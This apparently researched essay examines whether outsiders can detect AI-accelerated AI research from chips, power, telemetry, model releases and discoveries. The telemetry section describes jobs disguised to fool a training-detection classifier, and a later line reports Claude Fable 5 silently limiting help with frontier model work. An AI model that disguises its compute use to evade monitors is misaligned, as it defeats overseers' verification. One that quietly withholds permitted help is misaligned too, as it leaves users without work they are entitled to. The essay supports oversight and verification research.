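Outsiders sometimes don't know whose work a data center is running. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 but doesn't report how they share the chips. It names no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest site by power. When outsiders learn how a company will use its chips, they usually learn it from people. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training. That information came from people familiar with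 the plan.

Better measurements of electricity would not easily solve this. The sites in the database typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A company that switched a fifth of its chips from serving customers to research might leave its power use almost unchanged. Even if power use fell, the cause could also be a fault, a quiet week for customers or a different mix of work.

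### Detecting training from inside the machines

Someone with access to the chips can tell much better what they are being used for. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce could be used to distinguish training from other work. They took nine readings once a second, including temperature, power draw and memory use. These readings do not expose the model or its data.

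The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. Some jobs trained models, some ran inference, and others did unrelated work such as scientific computing or cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognize the training jobs. It was right 98.2% of the time.

The method works because training and inference make different physical demands. During inference, the computer runs data forward through the model to produce an answer. During training, it also works backward to calculate how to adjust the model's numbers. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

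The classifier flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work. A flag was thus about 32 times as likely for training as for other work, which is far stronger evidence than a photograph could provide. But the experiments used machines with at most eight chips, while Abilene has hundreds of thousands. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar jobs, which the researchers had disguised using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

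Like METR's assessment of Anthropic, the readings Rahman and Tajdari describe depend on access, so they are not a signature that can be seen from outside a data center. A cloud provider could collect them from machines it rents out. A regulator monitoring a company that owns its machines would need tamper-resistant hardware and a secure way to receive the data.

A site's total power draw might contain some of the same information. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier findings that inference used less power than training in Microsoft's data centers. But an outsider would need detailed electricity readings, which are not normally public, and would have to separate this difference from changes in how busy the chips were.

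Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference could not show whether AI was doing more of a company's research. An internal model that designs experiments or writes research code is running inference, just as a chatbot is when it answers a customer, so the classifier would put both in the same category. It could still show that the company was training more than before, which would be useful.

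### Watching a rival closely enough to deter it

Some proposals for managing AI require governments to judge a rival's progress, not just count its chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

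*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) summarizes the argument that countries will deter one another from using superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, to gain dominance. According to this argument, countries know that the first to control superintelligence could dominate the others, so they watch their rivals' AI projects closely. If one saw a rival getting close, it would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme case with missiles. Each country expects this response and is therefore deterred from trying to dominate.

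The argument requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. They must also be able to distinguish it from ordinary work, or they might attack a data center that was only serving customers.

An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers argues that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable proxies for AI progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter as much. The essay cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025, as an example of a missed advance. It also describes how American officials could make the opposite mistake, by seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it was surging ahead when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service.

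The essay has three other objections. A breakthrough could happen faster than a rival could detect it and respond. Development may be spread over many laboratories, which would strain intelligence agencies' resources. And spying could raise tensions, partly because a government that learns enough to monitor a project may also learn enough to copy it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this in the original proposal. They wanted governments to develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, and they counted on espionage as well as visible infrastructure. They also suggested that AI could help with verification if development later became less centralized. AI Frontiers doubts that governments would make the distinction accurately and quickly, and notes that the AI verification tools did not yet exist.

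The proposal also has a reasonable defense that does not depend on good observation. A government considering a bid for dominance cannot know how much its rival's spies have learned, and even a moderate chance of being caught might deter it. But this reduces only the danger that a real bid goes unnoticed. One country could still mistake another's cloud computing service for such a bid and attack.

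The objection about proxies looks stronger after another year of better data. Epoch AI's coverage grew from 13 sites to 96, and its estimates can now show that one country or company has far more compute than another. This matters to rivals because a country with very little compute is less likely to be close to dominance. But when two countries both have plenty, more data centers would be weak evidence that either is making a bid for dominance, and a government would have to rely on spies or insiders to find out.

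## Why faster algorithmic progress may not show in compute

A company can improve its AI models by using more chips or by using the same chips better. Effective compute is physical compute times software efficiency. In the earlier example, physical compute grew 4-fold in a year and software efficiency grew 3-fold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Doubling the pace of software progress raised that to 36-fold, while physical compute still grew 4-fold.

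The fourfold figure is realistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. (Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more for the same money.)

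Doubling the pace of software progress less than doubles the pace of AI progress as a whole. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In this example, yearly growth rises from 12-fold to 36-fold, and overall progress is 44% faster because the logarithm of 36 is 1.44 times the logarithm of 12. If efficiency normally grew 10-fold a year, which is the best guess in the Epoch AI essay on software progress, yearly growth would rise from 40-fold to 400-fold and overall progress would be 62% faster.

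This arithmetic assumes that a company can change compute and efficiency independently. That assumption can be challenged, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If software progress could speed up only with a matching increase in chips, AI acceleration would show up in data centers.

### How far labor can replace experiments

The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Promising ideas therefore need to be tested at large scale, and a researcher who has ten of them but only enough chips to test one would gain little from ten more.

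Ryan Greenblatt's simple model of this trade-off appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and progress means the current speed of software improvement. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor and research compute doubles the speed. Doubling only the labor multiplies the speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed with compute fixed, a company needs 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labor rather than twice.

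Tripling "labor" here means that everyone at the company works three times as fast with no loss of quality, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Hiring three times as many people would help much less. An AI that writes 90% of a company's code may fall far short of a tenfold increase in labor, because writing code is only part of the job.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers quite different ones somewhat plausible. They change the answer a lot:

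| Exponents (labor, compute) | Speed if only compute doubles | Labor needed to double speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.23× | 2.7× |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.37× | 3.5× |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.62× | 10× |

In every row, enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. That may be wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula:

progress = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

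The weight γ measures how much compute matters, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the kind Greenblatt uses. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast progress can go. For example, suppose γ is 0.45, both inputs start at 1, and compute stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes 11 times the labor, and more labor can never raise the speed more than about 2.2-fold. With σ = 0.4, the limit is about 1.7-fold, so a company with a fixed stock of research chips could never double its pace, even with unlimited AI researchers.

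Greenblatt thinks σ is closer to 1, at least while neither input grows more than about 30-fold. The evidence for any particular value is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the whole debate rests on weak data and calls for targeted experiments. The Epoch AI essay suggests testing what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute.

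The model also leaves out diminishing returns, as Redwood Research acknowledges. If a company's research compute grew fourfold a year, the formula would predict that compute alone multiplied the speed of software progress by 1.87 each year, or by about 23 over five years. Progress has not sped up nearly that much, presumably because the remaining improvements get harder to find. "Fixed" compute is therefore best read as compute that keeps growing at its usual rate, and "doubled" compute as twice what the company would otherwise have had.

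AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all of that compute ran AI researchers and the company tripled it to 36%, the share left for everything else would drop from 88% to 64%. With Greenblatt's exponents, that drop would slow progress by about 13%, a modest loss if the extra labor is any good. A better model may also supply more labor on the same chips.

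### Finding chips without building anything

Suppose the company does need twice as much research compute. If research has been using 30% of its chips, the company can move another 30% over from serving customers. This doubles research compute without adding buildings, fans or substations.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how large such a shift could be. It proposes that companies slow down by moving chips away from research. In its illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Moving back from 20% to 66% would multiply research compute by 3.3. In Greenblatt's model, that would speed up software progress about 1.7-fold even if no one worked any faster.

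But moving chips from customers to research has a limit. A company that already gives research a share s of its compute can multiply that share by at most 1/s. At 64%, the limit is 1.56, and reaching it would mean ending service to every customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so Anthropic could not have doubled its research compute that year by taking chips from customers. A company that uses most of its compute to serve customers can increase its research compute by a much larger factor.

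A developer may also be unable to move some of those chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may not have the operational control to switch such chips to research.

Customers would also notice if a company took many chips away from them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. But Anthropic has been willing to put research first. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a digest of an interview with its finance chief Krishna Rao, quotes him as saying that the company will keep a minimum level of compute for developing models, even if that makes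 it harder to serve customers.

Software progress can free chips for research with less harm to customers. According to the same digest, new generations of models are now normally three times cheaper to serve. Suppose a company splits its compute evenly between research and customers. If serving customers then takes a third as much compute and demand stays the same, customers need only a sixth of the total. Research can use the other five sixths, a 67% increase. In practice, cheaper service tends to attract more use, which would offset some of the gain.

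Within its research compute, a company could also shorten or postpone a long training run and use the chips to try out ideas. It would give up some of the improvement that comes from bigger training runs, but the change wouldn't show up in the power bill or in the quality of service customers get.

Companies can also rent compute. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the leading developers at probably under half. A developer with enough money could therefore double its compute by renting chips already running in buildings that outsiders have counted. It might announce the contract, but the count of chips would not change.

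Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI speeds up a company's researchers, the company has good reason to give them proportionally more compute, because faster researchers produce more ideas worth testing. So AI acceleration may well come with more research compute, but not necessarily more total compute. Estimates from cooling equipment and chip sales can measure only the total.

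Outsiders need a company's help to see how it divides its chips. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report this split, along with how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company regards compute as among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That is fair if an auditor can read the company's logs. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would log every job with its owner, chip type and hours, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks for a third party to check. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because a company could use outside compute or label capability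 research as something else. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures.

### Methods that work better at scale

Software efficiency can improve without new research, because some methods become more valuable when a company uses them in a larger training run. Researchers call these methods scale-dependent. If they account for most software progress, then much of that progress requires growth in compute, which outsiders can see.

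The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT FutureTech paper that the Epoch AI essay discusses at length. The researchers compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. At a training scale of 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to predict text equally well. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times as much. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, about the size of the largest runs in the data they used, gives a factor of more than 20,000.

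Most of the other innovations they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at any scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the group's own summary, reports that together these cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Two changes whose savings depend on scale made up 91% of the total gain at the 2025 frontier: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

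The rate of software progress depends on the baseline. If a company trains a larger Transformer every year and changes nothing else, its efficiency rises every year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, but does not rise at all relative to the previous year's Transformer. According to the summary, progress that looks exponential against one baseline can be zero against another.

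Between the two measured sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, quadrupling compute, as in the 12-fold example, would raise efficiency about 1.8-fold with no new ideas. Research would then account for only the remaining factor of about 1.7 in the 3-fold growth in efficiency. Doubling the pace of research would raise that growth to about 5-fold instead of 9-fold, and effective compute would grow about 20-fold instead of 36-fold. The rate comes from one comparison between small models, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how scale-dependence could shrink a hidden speedup without eliminating it.

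This evidence should be treated cautiously. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and at 10^17 for LSTMs, so the researchers had to extrapolate across at least five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay also notes that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods should have contributed little in such a year, and according to the essay, better data is a more likely explanation.

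Scale may matter for discovery too, because researchers can overlook a method whose benefits appear only in large runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a survey of past innovations and some small tests. Josephson's team added three improvements that work at any scale to a model with about 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Together they gave the equivalent of 3.5 times the compute. The Transformer gives the equivalent of 10 to 50 times the compute, or more, at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, attracted little notice when researchers introduced it in 2019 because small models were not short of memory, and it became important only when models grew.

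However, a company can need a lot of compute for algorithmic progress without needing more than it already has. The leading companies already have clusters far larger than anything researchers had in 2019. If the benefits of a new method appear only on 10,000 chips, a company with several hundred thousand can test it many times without adding any. Josephson's own example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale, and DeepSeek already had enough chips to benefit from them, even though export controls had limited its access.

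Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had argued earlier that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few organizations could afford the very largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. This is a fair reason to doubt that a poor laboratory can keep up, but much weaker evidence that a rich company must keep building.

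### Davidson's reply on measuring the effect

In November 2026 Davidson made a different argument on the subject. The debate is about whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a roughly constant stock of chips. Many models of such an explosion depend on the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in the research inputs that produced it. If past efficiency gains owed a lot to growing compute, that ratio is too high, and an explosion is less likely than it seems.

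Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the correction to be small. Its size depends on the length of the interval measured. In one of his examples, which all use made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025. In 2026 it uses new methods to train a better one with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold.

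Some of that gain comes from the larger run. To remove that part, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three quarters of the measured progress.

The correction is modest because both sets of methods already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Only innovations made during the year can inflate the result, and compute grows just threefold in a year. A comparison between the methods of 2019 and those of 2025 would be inflated more, because the measured advantage of innovations made early in that period would have grown with years of increasing compute.

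Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress in this way. The numbers are invented, so they can't show that the real correction is small. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at constant compute. Until they do, the argument gives more reason to trust short-interval figures from inside a company than the long-run estimates that outsiders make from public models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependence could support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

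### Progress that comes from data

If better data explains much of software progress, scale-dependent algorithms matter less. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested data's contribution directly, using public model recipes and public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. A recipe is the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

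They could not simply compare how well the models predicted text, because the text itself was one of the things they were changing.

At the largest size, six years of improvements in data were worth 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes were worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe did not need new data to work. The separate effects of recipe and data, added together, accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

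The 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers drew on far more of the web, and they trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below most estimates for large models, as one would expect if many improvements help mainly at scale. Patel and Han argue that an experiment this small understates the gains from recipes. Much of the work on models went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, for example by preventing memory from running out, and these problems hardly arise in a small run. The experiment may also overstate the gains from data, because bad text harms a small model, which has little spare capacity, more than a large one.

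Patel and Han held compute constant and still found large gains from data. This shows that a substantial part of software progress can happen with no increase in compute, but it does not settle what drives progress in the largest models.

Data work may also be easy for AI to speed up. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and checking the results. If these tests work on small models, they use few chips, and a company could run many of them inside its existing buildings. If good data for small models is poor data for large ones, the tests need many more chips. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, which can leave a procurement trace, but a company doesn't have to buy text that it generates with its own models.

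### When a speedup would show

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the strongest case for visibility. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. Both time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper combines that fact with a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derives that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as slowly as the company has projected, the paper forecasts that AI agents will reach some milestones years later than the trend suggests.

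On this view, a company could double its pace only by raising the growth of its compute from 4-fold a year to 16-fold, which is a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Outsiders could hardly miss that. But the model rules out software accelerating sharply on a fixed stock of chips, so it partly assumes the answer to the question. Also, two quantities that both grow at constant rates will look proportional whether or not they are connected. A period in which one changed pace and the other didn't would test the claim. METR's study of Anthropic may be the first such case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found.

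Greenblatt's model predicts a much smaller visible change. If a company splits its compute equally between research and customers, and AI doubles the speed of its researchers, the company might add enough chips to double research compute while keeping customer compute the same. Software progress would double, and total compute would rise by half. But total compute that grows fourfold a year already rises by half every three and a half months. An outsider would see the company reach each size three or four months early, which is no more than the ordinary delay at a site like Abilene. Even if outsiders could measure the rise perfectly, customer demand could also explain it.

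If AI barely helped the researchers and the company tried to double its pace of algorithmic progress with chips alone, it would need about 4.7 times the research compute. Its total compute would rise 2.8-fold, to a level it would otherwise reach nine months later. Outsiders might well see that increase, but it would come from extra chips rather than AI acceleration.

A speedup lasting several years is more likely to show than one lasting six months, because improvements get harder to find and a company has to keep increasing its research effort to hold the faster pace. Better models might supply the extra labor, but if σ is well below 1, the lack of experiments would limit progress more each month. Once the company had moved or rented all the chips it could, it would have to build data centers or slow down. By the time the data centers were finished, much of the progress that made them necessary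 would already have happened.

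## What outsiders can infer from products, discoveries and people

If a company can speed up its research without adding chips, outsiders may do better to look at what the research produces. AI companies sell models, announce discoveries and employ people who talk, all of which follow the pace of research more closely than infrastructure such as cooling towers does. But unlike the Soviet Union, which could not control when its nuclear fallout reached Alaska, a company can choose when to release a model or publish a result.

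### Released models

The simplest method is to plot the best score on a test against time and see whether the line gets steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tried this with four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

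Almost any set of past scores will fit some curve that bends upward, so the researchers tested how well curves predicted later scores. They fitted eight curves to the earliest data, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity on a particular date, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test.

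Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. Their scores jumped at first and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated ECI growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

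WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

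Outsiders detected a doubling in the pace of progress using only public data, but they were slow to do so. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI had risen by 90% in April 2024. That analysis included a model released in November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change. It also dated the change to five months before the first reasoning model.

As far as anyone can tell, AI acceleration did not cause the break. Companies were using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers during training, and letting models use more compute on each question. Human researchers could have made both changes on their own.

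*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's page of running comments that began that year, uses this history to question more recent claims that AI coding agents sped up AI progress. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited agents with the first speedup, because they were not good enough at the time. The page questions whether agents caused the second, since Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

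Epoch AI's scores fit the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from February 2024 to August 2025, then by about 21 a year until June 2026. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster. The rival explanation therefore works only if Anthropic expanded this training late in 2025, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

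Industry-wide growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's spring 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this problem with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of their combined revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because Anthropic makes up more of it each year. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game, but it also depends on prices, marketing and how many chips a company has for serving customers.

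### Release dates and withheld models

A trend in released models shows when companies chose to sell them. A constant delay between completion and release would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but a changing delay can make progress look faster or slower than it was. For example, if a company finishes one model in January and a better one in July, and holds the first for six months and the second for two, customers get them in July and September. Six months of progress then seems to have taken two.

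The apparent pace of AI progress can depend heavily on whether a model is dated by its announcement or its full release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, two months after its previous model. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Mythos represented about six months of progress, which made the pace three times normal. Todd notes that if full release took another month, the pace would be twice normal. On Epoch AI's version of the index, outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use.

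Epoch AI tried to make its April test less sensitive to release dates. In one version, it drew lines between successive record scores so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The conclusions held, but the method does not account for models that only their developers have seen.

Outsiders saw contradictory signals in the second half of 2026. On September 1, the record ECI score was 162.5, unchanged since June 9 and nearly three points below Epoch AI's trend line. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about six points above the September trend line. An outsider might have inferred a slowdown in September and a speedup in November. But the companies may have been making steady progress, with better models in use internally over the summer.

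Even if companies released every model immediately, noise would hide a speedup for a while. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record extends five or six points above the trend in the second half of 2026. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record would take four or five months to rise above that interval. Fable 5.2 is at the interval's upper edge.

Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three difficult tests, so even a model twice as capable could hardly score higher on them.

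### Discoveries

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, and results obtained with it can become public before the release. OpenAI mentioned in its announcement that Astra had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Discoveries can therefore give earlier warning than releases, if the discoverer publishes them.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for such a warning in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. METR checked whether the rate of discovery had changed around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, because announcements of AI successes don't show whether the total is rising. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

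Researchers were finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might exploit) much faster in 2026 than in 2025. They reported 9 in the file-transfer program cURL in 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Microsoft's total was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, although only 1.3% of its 2026 entries credited AI.

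Better AI is only one possible cause. Companies were also spending far more to look for flaws, sometimes out of fear of what attackers with AI might find. Many of the new cURL flaws were minor. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers had exploited grew by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so the second figure may still rise.

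METR judged that mathematics had probably sped up but found the speedup hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers may not mean more discoveries, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Lists of famous open problems avoid this difficulty but are short. METR counted three AI-assisted solutions to listed problems in 2026, one of which covered only half of its problem, and regarded them as only weak evidence of acceleration.

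The seven algorithm records should be the most relevant to AI acceleration, and none showed a clear change. These records included the speed of training two small AI models, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the best theoretical method for multiplying large matrices. Stockfish had gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at that rate.

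METR found this puzzling, because a research team had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result on all five optimization problems it tried. Perhaps AI is worse at this kind of work than at finding software flaws, or people had spent less on it. METR also thought it quite plausible that AI companies were finding more efficient algorithms and keeping them secret. If they were, one would expect the public record to be flat, so a flat record is only weak evidence against acceleration inside the companies.

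The public may also have weaker tools for this work than the companies do. Anthropic limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help build frontier language models. At first the restriction was silent, so users might not have known about it.

### The NanoGPT contest

One of METR's seven records comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target and hardware stay the same, so a faster time reflects better methods. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

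METR sorted the records by how original they were. Methods that contestants took unchanged from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing methods gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. The three multiply to about 32, which matches the total after rounding. One invention, a training method called Muon, was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

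Four records were credited to both AI agents and people. The improvements were real but fairly shallow, and one agent found a setting that the program had silently ignored for months. METR cautions that recent human records were often no deeper, and that four cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts preceded these successes, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. In a July note, METR (2026) adds that public reports favor successes, which makes AI's contribution hard to compare with human effort.

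The contest also took little work by a large company's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports METR's later estimate that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% speedup, mostly on ideas that failed. By then the total speedup was 33-fold, or about 350 steps of 1%. At 16 hours each, that comes to 5,600 hours, or less than three years of work for one person. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, but even if the true figure were five times higher, a large company could do that much work in a few weeks.

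Agents have done better with more compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents spent two weeks in May on a version of the contest that measures training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600. The best agent started at 3,290 and reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between its starting point and the human record.

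The May experiment used about 14,000 chip-hours. A building with 50,000 chips, like the first one at Abilene, supplies that many in 17 minutes. A company could run such experiments every day without visibly changing its power use, and the public would learn of the results only if the company published them.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 and, according to AI Frontiers, shocked financial markets. The reasoning model had cost much less to develop than American companies were spending. Outsiders learned of this gain in efficiency from the published model, not from any data center.

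But R1 did not come out of nowhere. Epoch AI's table of scores includes DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, from December 26, less than four weeks before R1:

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 7, 2024 | 124.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 135.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 |

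V2 was already within about three points of the best model available when it came out. V3 was about two points behind the best model that did not use reasoning, and OpenAI had shown in September what reasoning could add. Anyone following these releases had good reason to expect a strong Chinese reasoning model before long. (Epoch AI calculated the scores later, so the comparison was less clear at the time.)

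Officials seem to have missed R1 much as they missed Dimona, by failing to put together evidence they could already have had. The case offers less hope of detecting progress at a company that wants secrecy, because DeepSeek supplied most of the clues itself. If it had kept V3 and R1 for internal use, outsiders would have had to judge its progress from its older models.

### Comparing capacity with public traffic

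Another idea is to look for a company that has far more inference capacity than its customers could be using. The leftover capacity might be running AI researchers:

unexplained inference = inference capacity − (public traffic × compute per unit of traffic)

This calculation, like the krypton-85 one, subtracts one large uncertain quantity from another. Suppose outsiders estimate capacity at 100 units and customer use at 80, which leaves 20. If the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true capacity could be anywhere from 71 to 140 units, and the remainder anywhere from 0 to 60.

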